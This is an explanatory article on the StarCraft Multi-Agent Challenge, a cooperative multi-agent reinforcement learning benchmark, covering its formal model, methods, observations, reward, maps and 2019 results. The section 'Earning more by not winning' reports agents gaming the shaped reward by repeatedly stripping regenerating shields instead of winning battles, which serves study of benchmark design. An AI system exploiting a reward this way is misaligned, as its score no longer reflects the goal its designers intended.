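# The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge: what its scenarios test and where it falls short

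## Cooperative micromanagement and why a benchmark was built for it

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a benchmark for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error to act as a team. It consists of 14 small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in scripted AI controls all the units on the other. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues released SMAC in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) to give researchers a common way to compare methods, and it became the most used test in its field.

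### StarCraft II and the control of single units

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment in which players act at the same time. Each player commands one of three races with quite different units: the human Terrans, the technologically advanced Protoss or the insect-like Zerg. To win a full game, a player gathers minerals and gas, constructs production buildings, builds an army and destroys every building the opponent owns, as Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) explain in *StarCraft II*. A game takes from a few minutes to an hour.

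StarCraft players distinguish macromanagement, which covers the economy and broad strategy, from micromanagement, or "micro", the moment-to-moment control of individual units in a fight. Good micro can let a smaller army beat a larger one. *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2016) used battles from the original StarCraft, including 15 Marines (basic Terran infantry) against 16, and reported that a human expert wins all of them against the built-in AI by pulling back injured units and concentrating fire. A full game offers only scattered chances to practise micro between long stretches of building, and both amateurs and professionals practise it in isolation. In 2012 Blizzard published StarCraft Master, a set of challenge missions that inspired some of SMAC's maps.

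### What a team of learners has to solve

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, to increase its total reward. In the cooperative multi-agent version, several agents act at once and share one reward.

A wildlife rescue task in *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows how a shared reward affects agents' choices. In its smallest form, two rescuers chase wounded animals that run faster than they do. Each rescuer acts on its own local view, and they receive a reward only when both catch the same animal at the same moment. A failed joint attempt on a more valuable animal brings a larger penalty, so the pair tends to settle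 on the least valuable one.

The standard formal model of such a problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Samvelyan and colleagues write as the tuple G = ⟨S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a SMAC battle |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible true states of the environment | the condition of every unit on the map |
| U | the actions open to each agent; one choice per agent forms the joint action **u** | moving, or attacking a particular enemy |
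| P | the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action | the game engine |
| r | the reward for a state and a joint action, the same number for every agent | by default, a score for damage, kills and victory |
| Z | the possible observations | what one unit can register nearby |
| O | the function that fixes which observation each agent receives in each state | a limited field of view around the unit |
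| n | the number of agents | 2 to 27 |
| γ | the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks rewards that come later | 0.99 in the launch experiments |

Each agent *a* accumulates a history τᵃ of its own observations and actions, and its policy πᵃ(uᵃ | τᵃ) gives the probability of each action based only on that history. Agents need the history because the latest observation can leave out relevant information, such as the presence of an enemy that has just moved out of view. The team tries to maximise the expected value of its return, Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … Many of the methods below estimate a joint action-value, Q(s, **u**), which is the expected return if the team takes joint action **u** in state s and then follows its current policies.

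Partial views make this far harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explains that for problems of finite length, computing the best policy for one agent that observes everything takes polynomial time in the worst case, while solving a Dec-POMDP takes essentially doubly exponential time. Nobody expects exact solutions for battles of any size, so researchers rely on approximate learning, which faces three difficulties.

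Each agent's teammates change while it learns, a problem called non-stationarity. Suppose one rescuer learns that heading north earns a good reward, which is true only while its partner heads north too. When the partner tries something else, the same action in the same situation earns a different reward. The guarantees for a single learner assume an environment with fixed rules, so they don't apply here.

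A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which agents earned it, a problem called credit assignment. A Marine that stands idle through a won battle collects the same reward as the Marines that won it. Individual rewards do not easily solve this, because they often fail to encourage an agent to sacrifice itself for the team. An older method compares the team's reward with the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a default action. This requires a simulator that can replay the same moment with only that agent's action changed, and Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that StarCraft offers no way to do this.

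Finally, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. On the SMAC map 5m_vs_6m, where five Marines fight six, each agent has 12 actions: four directions of movement, stop, a "no-op" for dead units, and one attack for each enemy. Together the five agents have 12⁵ = 248,832 joint actions at every step, compared with only 60 actions if each agent's are counted separately. On the map with the most agents, where 27 Marines fight 30, there are 36²⁷, or about 10⁴², joint actions. Random exploration fails in a space of this size. Usunier and colleagues observed that randomising units' actions mostly disorganises them, and they lose the battle before they have gathered useful feedback.

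### Training together, acting alone

Most current methods take advantage of training in a simulator, where the training program can read everything. In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), the learning algorithm may use the full state and all the agents' histories, but each trained policy depends only on its own agent's history. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats CTDE as a design principle rather than a single algorithm, and Amato knows of no formal definition of it. The methods common in SMAC research differ mainly in how much central information they use and where they use it.

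Independent Q-learning (IQL) uses the least. Each agent learns its own action-value Qₐ(τᵃ, uᵃ) and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The example of the rescuers shows why IQL has no convergence guarantee, but Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call it a surprisingly strong baseline in practice.

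Value decomposition networks (VDN) learn one team value, Q_tot, as the sum of one value per agent. Training fits the sum to the shared reward, and this fitting also determines how the value is divided among the agents. The sum is highest when each agent picks its own highest-valued action, so the agents don't need to search through the joint actions.

QMIX, by Rashid and colleagues, keeps that last property but does not simply sum the agents' values. It combines them with a mixing network under a monotonicity condition, ∂Q_tot/∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent *a*, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. The network meets this condition because its weights are non-negative. These weights depend on the global state during training, but the agents don't need the mixing network after training.

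A small game from the same paper shows what QMIX gains over VDN. Two agents each choose A or B, and the team receives 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. VDN adds a separate value for each agent, and no such sum can reproduce these payoffs. The closest fit values the best outcome at 6.5 instead of 8. Rashid and colleagues added an earlier step in which one agent decides whether the team plays this game or takes a guaranteed 7. VDN underestimated the best outcome and took the 7, while QMIX learned the payoffs exactly and collected the 8.

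The condition limits which payoff tables QMIX can represent. If the payoff for two As changes from 0 to 2, each agent's better action depends on what its partner does in the same instant. QMIX cannot represent this table exactly, although it still finds the best pair of actions. Combat plausibly contains similar cases, since whether a shot is useful or wasted depends on how many teammates are firing at the same enemy.

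The remaining methods adjust the policy directly. A second network, the critic, estimates how well things are going, and only training needs it. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), the method of Foerster and colleagues, addresses credit assignment with a critic that receives the global state and everyone's actions. For each agent it computes

Aᵃ(s, **u**) = Q(s, **u**) − Σ πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) Q(s, (**u**⁻ᵃ, u′)),

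where **u**⁻ᵃ stands for the teammates' actions and the sum runs over all the actions u′ that agent *a* could have taken. The subtracted term is the value the team could expect on average if that agent drew its action afresh while the others kept theirs. What is left measures the agent's own contribution, and nobody has to replay the battle.

Independent PPO (IPPO) and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) both adapt proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent algorithm that stays stable by limiting how much one update can change the probability of an action. IPPO's critic uses an agent's local history, while MAPPO's receives global information. Amato reports that the two typically perform about equally well on the standard benchmarks. He counts IPPO as a CTDE method despite its name, because all agents train one shared network in the usual implementation.

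### The field before 2019

Researchers working on single agents had shared test suites, such as the Atari games of the Arcade Learning Environment and MuJoCo's simulations of moving bodies. Samvelyan and colleagues saw no equivalent for teams of agents that each see only part of their environment. They wrote that most papers relied on "one-off toy problems", which could be overly simple or tuned to the algorithm that the paper proposed, so readers could not tell whether a new method was better or had only been tested on an easier problem.

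StarCraft combat was already popular, but each group used its own version in the original game. Usunier and colleagues gave their system full information about the battle and had the units choose one after another, each knowing the choices made before it. In *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets*, Peng, Wen and colleagues (2017) let units exchange information through the network, had them output continuous quantities such as the angle and distance of an attack, and added individual rewards for local skirmishes. Neither system had to work with decentralised execution. The experiments by Foerster and colleagues in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) were closer to SMAC, with a separate agent for each unit and a partial view for each agent. They could not compare their results directly with the earlier work, which had not reported absolute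 win rates.

Foerster and colleagues also measured how much the set-up alone could affect win rates. They cut each unit's view down to its firing range, which also took away the "attack-move" order that automatically walks a unit into range. They tested a simple hand-written rule that has all units advance and shoot the same enemy until it dies. The restriction lowered the rule's win rate from 98% to 66% in battles with five Marines a side, and from 74% to 35% with three a side. The rule did not learn anything, so the whole difference came from the conditions. Comparing two papers' win rates on nominally the same battle could therefore reveal very little about which method was better.

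SMAC standardized the test conditions. Samvelyan and colleagues specified the maps, the rules for observations and actions, and the evaluation procedure, and they asked researchers not to change the map files or the opponent's difficulty. They also published PyMARL, a code base that implements IQL, VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and COMA. They built on StarCraft II because, as Rashid and colleagues explain, its developers actively support it and it is a more stable environment than the original game.

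However, SMAC and QMIX share many authors, and Rashid and colleagues present the benchmark as a means of evaluating QMIX. This does not show that the maps favour QMIX, but it is awkward given the complaint about environments tuned to the algorithm under test.

Rashid and colleagues meant SMAC to contain these features of real multi-agent systems: partial observability, many agents, diverse units, long-term planning, high-dimensional observations, large sets of actions, closely coordinated teamwork, and randomness. At least two of these, randomness and partial observability, were open to doubt from the start. Vinyals and colleagues describe StarCraft II as "mostly deterministic", with weapon speed and the order in which the game updates units as its main random elements. Amato cites SMAC as an example of a nearly fully observable domain.

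### Why SMAC is not StarCraft II

SMAC uses the game's engine, but its agents do not play the full game. In the interface that Vinyals and colleagues designed for full matches, a single agent plays as a person would, moving a camera and choosing among roughly 10⁸ point-and-click actions. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached an impressive level of play in 2019, also used one central controller for its whole side. Each SMAC agent commands one unit, receives numerical data about nearby units and has at most 70 actions. It has no economy to run, and its field of view and firing range can differ from those the unit has in the real game.

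Samvelyan and colleagues state that they did not intend SMAC for training agents to play full matches. AlphaStar operates at a larger scale but had not already solved SMAC's problem, because its central controller decides for all its units together and never has to predict what a teammate with a different view will do.

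## What each agent sees, can do and is rewarded for

A SMAC battle runs in time steps. In each step, all the agents choose their actions, and the game engine then plays the battle forward by a fixed number of frames. Samvelyan and colleagues asked researchers not to change certain settings, including the number of frames per step.

### The view from one unit

An agent receives data about everything within 9 of the game's distance units of its own unit, whatever that unit's type. For each living ally or enemy in range, the observation includes its distance, its horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent, its health, its shield and its type. Only Protoss units have shields, which absorb damage before health does and grow back if the unit goes without damage for a while. According to SMAC's documentation, the agent also receives its own unit's health, shield and type.

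The agent receives all of this as a fixed-length list of numbers, with each feature divided by its maximum value, so a Marine with 15 of its 45 hit points left appears as 0.33. Every other unit in the battle has its own place in the list. When a unit leaves the circle, its place looks the same as if the unit were dead, so an agent can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one. Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the same is true of enemies.

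An agent with a memory can make a better guess, because it may recall that the missing teammate was nearly dead a moment ago. The agents in the launch experiments therefore used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Memory can also help make up for the fact that an agent does not observe its own cooldown, the short time its weapon needs between shots.

Samvelyan and colleagues trained QMIX with and without the recurrent layer on two maps. The agents did not need the layer on 3s5z, where each side has three Stalkers (ranged Protoss units) and five Zealots (Protoss melee fighters). It was crucial on 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers have to kite five Zealots, probably in part because agents cannot see their weapon cooldown. A kiting unit therefore has to remember when it last fired to know when to turn and shoot. Zawalski and colleagues later trained agents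 without memory to win on every map except, possibly, 3s_vs_5z. Their failure there is hard to interpret because their agents had also found a flaw in the reward on that map.

SMAC can also give each agent the last actions of visible teammates and the height and walkability of eight points around its unit. The launch experiments left out both. On the map corridor, where six Zealots should block a narrow passage against 24 Zerglings (small, fast Zerg melee units), the agents in those experiments had to learn to use the passage without terrain readings.

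### The full state, for training only

During training, the environment also provides the global state, which covers every unit on the map, whether or not any agent can see it. The state contains the units' coordinates relative to the centre of the map, the features in the agents' observations, and every agent's last action. It also contains the cooldown of each allied unit or, for a Medivac (a Terran aircraft that heals other units), the energy it has left for healing. QMIX's mixing network and MAPPO's critic can use this information.

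A critic can learn better from the agents' observations than from the full state. Zawalski and colleagues compared a critic that received the state with one that received all the agents' observations joined together, using MA-Trace, an actor-critic method designed to collect battles on many machines at once. The difference was small on most maps, usually in favour of the observations. On corridor and on 6h_vs_8z, where six Hydralisks (ranged Zerg units) fight eight Zealots, the critic with the state learned much more slowly and often failed. A third version with both inputs did no better than the one with observations alone.

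They did not establish the cause but suspected that some information in the observations is hard to compute from the state. Distance is a plausible example because each observation lists the distance to every visible enemy, while a network that receives only map coordinates has to learn to calculate it for every pair of units.

### Actions and the action mask

Besides the four moves, stop and no-op, each agent has one attack action per enemy. Medivacs have no weapon, so they choose a teammate to heal instead of an enemy to attack.

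Each agent therefore has six actions plus one for each enemy. The total ranges from 7 on 2s_vs_1sc, where two Stalkers attack one Spine Crawler (a Zerg defensive structure), to 70 on 2c_vs_64zg, where two Colossi (huge Protoss walking machines) face 64 Zerglings. With only two agents, 2c_vs_64zg has 70² = 4,900 joint actions, far fewer than 5m_vs_6m. The map is hard because each agent has to learn the values of 64 separate attacks on targets of the same type.

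Each attack action refers to a numbered enemy, and the numbers are the same for the whole team, so three Marines that all choose "attack enemy 4" fire at the same target. To focus fire, several agents have to pick the same number in the same step, without exchanging messages and from slightly different views.

At every step, the environment gives each agent an action mask that marks its valid actions. On 5m_vs_6m, a living Marine on open ground with no enemy in range has 5 valid actions out of 12. With two enemies in range it has 7, and once it is dead it has 1. The *SMAC* code repository from WhiRL, the Oxford research group behind the benchmark, includes a short example in which every agent picks at random from its valid actions, so even these untrained agents never attempt an impossible attack.

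The mask also shows agents which enemies are close enough to hit. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) suspect that agents can learn to put a heavy weight on attacking at all times, because the mask removes the attack whenever it would be impossible. They removed the mask in one especially hard variant of their successor benchmark, where an invalid action does nothing.

### One firing range for every unit

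Agents of all unit types can attack only enemies within a distance of 6. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this limit partly to curb the game's attack-move order. Agents can see to a distance of 9, so they have to learn to approach visible enemies that are out of range before firing at them.

The limit works as intended for units whose real range is about 6. Zealots and Zerglings have to stand next to their targets to hit them, but their agents can also choose to attack from a distance of 6. As Ellis and colleagues explain, the game then makes the unit walk up to the enemy and strike. A melee agent therefore still gets a short attack-move and does not have to learn the last part of the approach. SMACv2 replaces the uniform ranges with ones close to those in the real game.

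### Why the agents' units do not fire back on their own

In an ordinary game of StarCraft II, an idle unit automatically shoots back when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for the learning side by creating copies of the game's units and changing two settings, one that makes a unit look for nearby targets and one that makes it respond to an attack. The enemy's units keep their normal behaviour. Anyone who adds a map has to use similar copies, known in the repository as "RL units".

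The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge disables units' automatic return fire so that agents have to discover tactics themselves, with as little help as possible from the game's own AI. If units fired back automatically, a team that had only learned to choose "stop" would still deal damage and collect reward for it. Without automatic fire, units attack only when an agent chooses to. This makes early training harder, because a team that does not attack is shot down by the scripted enemy without firing back.

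### When a battle ends

A battle ends when every unit on one side is dead or when it reaches a time limit. If the time runs out, the agents lose, even if they have more units left than the enemy. D4MARL's documentation page *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)* lists the limit for each map. Across the benchmark's 14 maps, the limits range from 70 steps on 5m_vs_6m to 400 on 2c_vs_64zg and corridor. On 3s_vs_5z, which needs a long retreat, the limit is 250.

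SMAC avoids restarting StarCraft II after each short battle because that would slow down training. When one army is dead, the environment kills the remaining units with a debugging command. This triggers a script that puts all the units back in their original places with full health. The enemy then receives an order to attack the agents' starting point, which brings the two sides together quickly. Each battle on a map therefore starts from the same position, which later critics of the benchmark emphasized.

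### The default reward

Researchers report the win rate, but agents do not train on it directly. By default, the team receives one point for each point of damage to enemy health or shields, 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 points for winning. The environment then multiplies these rewards by a constant so that the highest possible total on each map is about 20.

On 5m_vs_6m, the six enemy Marines have 45 hit points each, so the team can earn 6 × 45 = 270 points for damage, 6 × 10 = 60 for kills and 200 for winning, for a maximum of 530. This maximum is scaled to 20, so each raw point is worth 20/530, or about 0.038, and the victory bonus is worth about 7.5. A team that kills five Marines, does no damage to the sixth and then loses earns 5 × 45 + 5 × 10 = 275 raw points, or about 10.4 after scaling, which is more than half the maximum reward.

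The bonus is a fixed 200 points, so it makes up a smaller share of the reward on maps where the enemy army has more total health. The table gives the same calculation for two other maps. A Zealot has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and a Zergling has 35 hit points.

| Map | Points for damage | Points for kills | Points for winning | Total | Value of winning, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
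| 5m_vs_6m | 6 × 45 = 270 | 60 | 200 | 530 | 7.5 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 5 × 150 = 750 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 64 × 35 = 2,240 | 640 | 200 | 3,080 | 1.3 |

On 2c_vs_64zg, two Colossi that kill 63 of the 64 Zerglings and then die earn a reward of about 18.4. A team that wins nine battles out of ten and earns nothing in the tenth averages 18.0, so maximising reward would favour the team that never wins. The example is extreme, since a team that can kill 63 Zerglings will usually kill the last one. But it shows that average reward can rise without a rise in win rate, so reward curves cannot replace win-rate curves.

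The default reward also does not penalize damage to the team's own units or their deaths, although a dead unit can deal no more damage. A Medivac gets no direct reward for healing. Healing increases the reward only if the units it saves go on to do more damage, which makes credit assignment harder. SMAC's documentation describes optional penalties for damage taken, lost units and defeat, but the launch experiments used only the positive reward terms.

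### Earning more by not winning

If a team could deal each point of damage only once, it would have to win to earn the highest total, though an imperfect team might still settle for losing with a high score. But shields grow back, and the team can earn points for destroying them again, so the highest total may not require a victory.

On 3s_vs_5z, the Stalkers face five Zealots. If they strip every shield, let them all recover and strip them again, the second round earns 5 × 50 = 250 extra points, more than the 200 for winning. The victory bonus also comes last. Samvelyan and colleagues estimate that the Stalkers must kite for at least 100 steps, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward 100 steps away to about 37% of its value.

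Zawalski and colleagues saw agents learn to exploit this. Early in training, their MA-Trace agents won almost every battle on the map. Then the agents began to keep the Zealots alive, so the average reward rose quickly while the win rate fell and became unstable. The median final win rate over ten training runs was 0%. For the same map, their comparison table lists 98% for QMIX and 100% for both MAPPO and IPPO, so not every method ends up using the exploit. The length of training may have mattered, since the MA-Trace runs lasted up to three days, or roughly 300 million steps.

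The designers of SMAC had met the same problem. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, that policies passed up chances to kill Protoss units, waited for their shields to recover and damaged them again. They add that a patch later closed the loophole, but give no date. Zawalski's team ran into the loophole two years after the benchmark's release, so either the patch came later or it did not reach the version they used.

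SMAC also offers a sparse reward, which gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. This almost entirely removes the conflict between earning reward and winning battles. If a team wins a share p of its battles, its average reward before discounting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which rises linearly with the win rate. But a new team loses nearly every battle and receives −1 whatever it tries, so it has little to learn from. Zawalski and colleagues call learning from wins and losses alone prohibitively hard on most maps.

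Researchers could instead adjust the shaped reward for each map, for instance by raising the victory bonus on 2c_vs_64zg. The environment has settings for this, but SMAC's documentation strongly discourages it. A method might then win more battles than a rival only because its rewards were better tuned.

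## The maps and their difficulty levels

The rules for observing, acting and earning reward are the same on every SMAC map, but the armies, starting positions, terrain and time limit differ. Most map names give the number and type of units on each side: m is a Marine, s a Stalker, z a Zealot, c a Colossus, h a Hydralisk, zg a Zergling and sc a Spine Crawler. MMM2 has Marines, Marauders (sturdier Terran infantry) and Medivacs. The map bane_vs_bane is named after Banelings, Zerg units that run at their targets and explode.

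In the final version of their paper, from December 2019, Samvelyan and colleagues settled on 14 maps.

| Map | Agents' army | Enemy army | Type | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | Micro-trick (alternating fire) | Easy |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | Symmetric | Easy |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | Symmetric | Easy |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | Symmetric | Easy |
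| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | Asymmetric | Easy |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | Micro-trick (positioning) | Hard |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same | Micro-trick (positioning) | Hard |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | Asymmetric | Hard |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | Micro-trick (kiting) | Hard |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | Asymmetric | Super Hard |
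| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | Micro-trick (focus fire) | Super Hard |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | Asymmetric | Super Hard |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | Asymmetric | Super Hard |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | Micro-trick (walling off) | Super Hard |

These levels are separate from StarCraft II's own difficulty setting for the built-in AI, which is "very difficult" on every map, Easy ones included.

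### Symmetric, asymmetric and micro-trick maps

On a symmetric map, both sides have the same units, so the agents can win only by using them better than the script does. If all the units are of one type, the team mainly needs to focus fire without overkill. The three symmetric maps in the table all mix types, and some types counter others, which means they are extremely effective against them. Zealots counter Stalkers, for example. One reason a unit may counter another is that it deals bonus damage to a particular kind of armour. The observations don't include these matchups, so the agents have to learn them from the battles they win and lose, and then learn to protect their vulnerable teammates.

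Asymmetric maps give the enemy at least one extra unit. They require the same skills but leave less room for error. Choosing the right target matters more, and the agents have to consider the enemies' remaining health when they choose.

The designers built each micro-trick map around a particular tactic. Samvelyan and colleagues consider kiting the only way to win on 3s_vs_5z. On corridor, the six Zealots need to use the terrain, which units needn't do on the symmetric maps. Army size is a poor guide to the balance of a micro-trick map, since two Colossi can beat 64 Zerglings.

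The map types overlap. The armies on bane_vs_bane are identical, yet it counts as a micro-trick map rather than a symmetric one. 6h_vs_8z is also a micro-trick map, but its Hydralisks are outnumbered, as on an asymmetric map, and its trick, focus fire, helps on nearly all the other maps.

### A list that changed

When Samvelyan and colleagues presented SMAC at a conference in May 2019, it had 22 maps. By December they had cut the list to 14, but the other maps remained available, and the repository now holds 23. The nine outside the final list are 3m, 8m, 25m, MMM, 8m_vs_9m, 2m_vs_1z, 3s_vs_3z, 3s_vs_4z and so_many_baneling. They include every map on which two equal armies of a single unit type meet.

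Most of the nine maps left out of the final list are easy, so an average over "all SMAC maps" depends on which list a researcher uses. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2021) covers all 23 maps. Its QMIX win rates average 95% on the nine extra maps and about 82% on the 14 in the final list.

### The 2019 experiment

Samvelyan and colleagues trained IQL, COMA, VDN and QMIX on all 14 maps, with five seeds for each method on each map. This came to 280 training runs of 8 to 16 hours each. They chose five seeds as a compromise between statistical significance and computing requirements.

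Training paused every 10,000 steps while the agents fought 32 test battles with exploration switched off. The test win rate is the share of these battles they won. A method's final score on a map is the highest median win rate across its five runs in any test during the last 250,000 steps, or about 25 tests. This makes the scores somewhat too high, because the best of 25 noisy tests is usually better than a typical one. Agents that win half their battles in the long run would score at least nine percentage points too high or too low in more than a third of single tests. Taking the median of five runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

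The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge also reports results for a scripted rule with no learning. The whole team attacks the closest enemy until it is dead, then moves on to the next closest. The rule ignores the limits on what each unit can see, so it has more information than the trained agents. Its score is the average over 1,000 battles, so it does not benefit from picking the best test result.

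| Map | QMIX | VDN | IQL | COMA | Scripted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| 2s3z | 99 | 97 | 75 | 43 | 90 |
| 3s5z | 97 | 84 | 10 | 1 | 42 |
| 1c3s5z | 97 | 91 | 21 | 31 | 81 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 97 | 97 | 34 | 7 | 12 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 58 | 21 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| bane_vs_bane | 85 | 94 | 99 | 64 | 43 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 70 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 87 | 91 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
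| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| corridor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Test win rates in percent.*

QMIX averages 65% across the 14 maps, VDN 53% and IQL 31%. COMA averages 17.5%, slightly below the scripted rule's 19%. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried QTRAN, a value-decomposition method without QMIX's monotonicity condition, on three of the easiest maps. It did poorly on 3s5z, and on 2s3z it learned far more slowly than VDN and QMIX, so they did not test it on the other maps.

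One explanation for COMA's weakness is that it learns only from battles its current policy has just fought, while the other three methods also reuse older battles and so get more out of each one. Rashid and colleagues tested whether the design of COMA's critic was to blame instead, but rebuilding it to resemble QMIX's network had little effect. MAPPO and IPPO also learn only from fresh battles, yet Yu and colleagues found that they matched or beat QMIX on most maps with the same number of training steps.

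On six of the 14 maps VDN did as well as QMIX or better, and most of QMIX's lead comes from 2c_vs_64zg, 27m_vs_30m and MMM2. Rashid and colleagues concluded that most of QMIX's advantage came from a network that was easier to train and from access to the global state, rather than from its ability to represent payoffs that VDN's sum cannot. They found that the mixing networks QMIX had learned on 2c_vs_64zg and 3s5z were almost linear at nearly every step. A version of QMIX that could only learn linear mixing, but kept the extra layer, performed nearly as well on the maps they tested. VDN itself improved greatly on MMM2 when they added one layer to its agents' networks, so its 1% on that map in 2019 partly reflects the size of the network.

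### Levels based on the scores

Samvelyan and colleagues sorted the maps into levels after running these experiments, "based on the performance of the algorithms". The Easy maps are the five on which QMIX won more than 95% of its battles. They serve mainly as a check that a new method works at all. The Super Hard maps are the five on which every method did poorly, though QMIX made real progress on two. The remaining four are Hard.

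No property of a battle, such as the number of units or the balance between the armies, determines its level, and Samvelyan and colleagues gave no numerical threshold. QMIX won 69% of its battles on the Super Hard map MMM2, but only 58% on the Hard map 2c_vs_64zg. The levels also depend on which methods the researchers tested. If they had tested only IQL, bane_vs_bane would be one of the easiest maps and 3s5z one of the harder ones.

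Other researchers classify some maps differently. The D4MARL documentation lists 3s5z and 10m_vs_11m as Hard and bane_vs_bane as Easy, so two papers that report an average over the "Hard" maps may have used different sets of maps.

The levels also go out of date as methods improve. Yu and colleagues reported that MAPPO won at least 84% of battles on each of the five Super Hard maps and 100% on corridor, where QMIX scored 1% in 2019. Ellis and colleagues described performance on SMAC as near-perfect by 2022. Researchers still use the three labels, but these now mostly reflect how hard the maps were for four methods in 2019.

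WhiRL states in the repository that changes to StarCraft II have made the data from the original runs obsolete, and tells users not to compare that data with new results.

### What makes particular maps hard

The difficulty on 2c_vs_64zg is the large number of possible targets. IQL won 7% of its battles there and VDN 21%.

Being outnumbered makes a map much harder when the armies are otherwise the same. 3s5z_vs_3s6z differs from 3s5z only in having one extra enemy Zealot, which cut QMIX's win rate from 97% to 2% and VDN's from 84% to 2%. On 5m_vs_6m, where the enemy has 20% more Marines, both QMIX and VDN stopped improving at about 70%. Samvelyan and colleagues say that winning this map consistently requires precise control.

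Having more agents can make a map harder even when the odds are almost the same. The enemy has 10% more Marines on 10m_vs_11m and 11% more on 27m_vs_30m, but VDN's win rate was 97% on the smaller map and 0% on the larger one, and QMIX's fell from 97% to 49%. The larger map has 27 agents instead of 10, and each agent chooses among 36 actions instead of 17. Credit assignment is also harder because each agent contributes less to the shared reward.

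A large team doesn't always make a map hard, however. On bane_vs_bane, where the agents control 24 units, IQL won 99% of its battles although it uses no central information. QMIX won 85%, and its results varied widely between runs. Samvelyan and colleagues do not explain why the simplest method did best.

On 3s_vs_5z, the long retreat delays the reward. VDN and QMIX still reached win rates of 91% and 87%, but IQL reached only 45% and COMA never won.

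Samvelyan and colleagues suspect that exploration is the problem on many of the Super Hard maps, because the agents rarely or never try the behaviour that would win and so cannot learn its value. The way the value-based agents explored makes this plausible. Each agent began by choosing all its actions at random, independently of the others, and reduced the share of random choices to 5% over the first 50,000 steps. After that, all six Zealots on corridor would choose at random in the same step only about once in 20⁶, or 64 million, steps, and even then their moves would hardly ever form a wall. If the values they had learned so far did not already lead them towards the passage, they would not reach it together by chance.

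The 2019 experiment did not test this hypothesis. Some support comes from MAVEN, an extension of QMIX in which the agents share a signal, chosen at the start of each battle, to coordinate their exploration. Rashid and colleagues cite significant gains for MAVEN on some SMAC maps. But its creators also designed it to overcome the limits on what QMIX can represent, so the gains may not all come from exploration.

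Later results suggest that the Super Hard maps are not all hard for the same reason. When Yu and colleagues tuned QMIX and trained it for up to 10 million steps, it won 84% of its battles on corridor but only 9% on 6h_vs_8z.

### Does the weak scripted rule show that the maps need complex behaviour?

The scripted rule never won on nine of the 14 maps. Samvelyan and colleagues infer that SMAC requires more complex behaviour than "naively focus-firing the closest enemy", and that this makes it an interesting and challenging benchmark. The first claim follows directly from the scores, but the second needs more evidence because an almost equally simple rule might have done far better.

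The clearest example is 2s_vs_1sc, an Easy map where the rule lost every battle but all four learning methods won at least 98%. The trick there is alternating fire, in which the two Stalkers take turns drawing the enemy's attacks. It is simple, but the rule doesn't use it and so loses. Similarly, the rule never retreats, so its 0% win rate on 3s_vs_5z shows only that a team that doesn't kite loses there.

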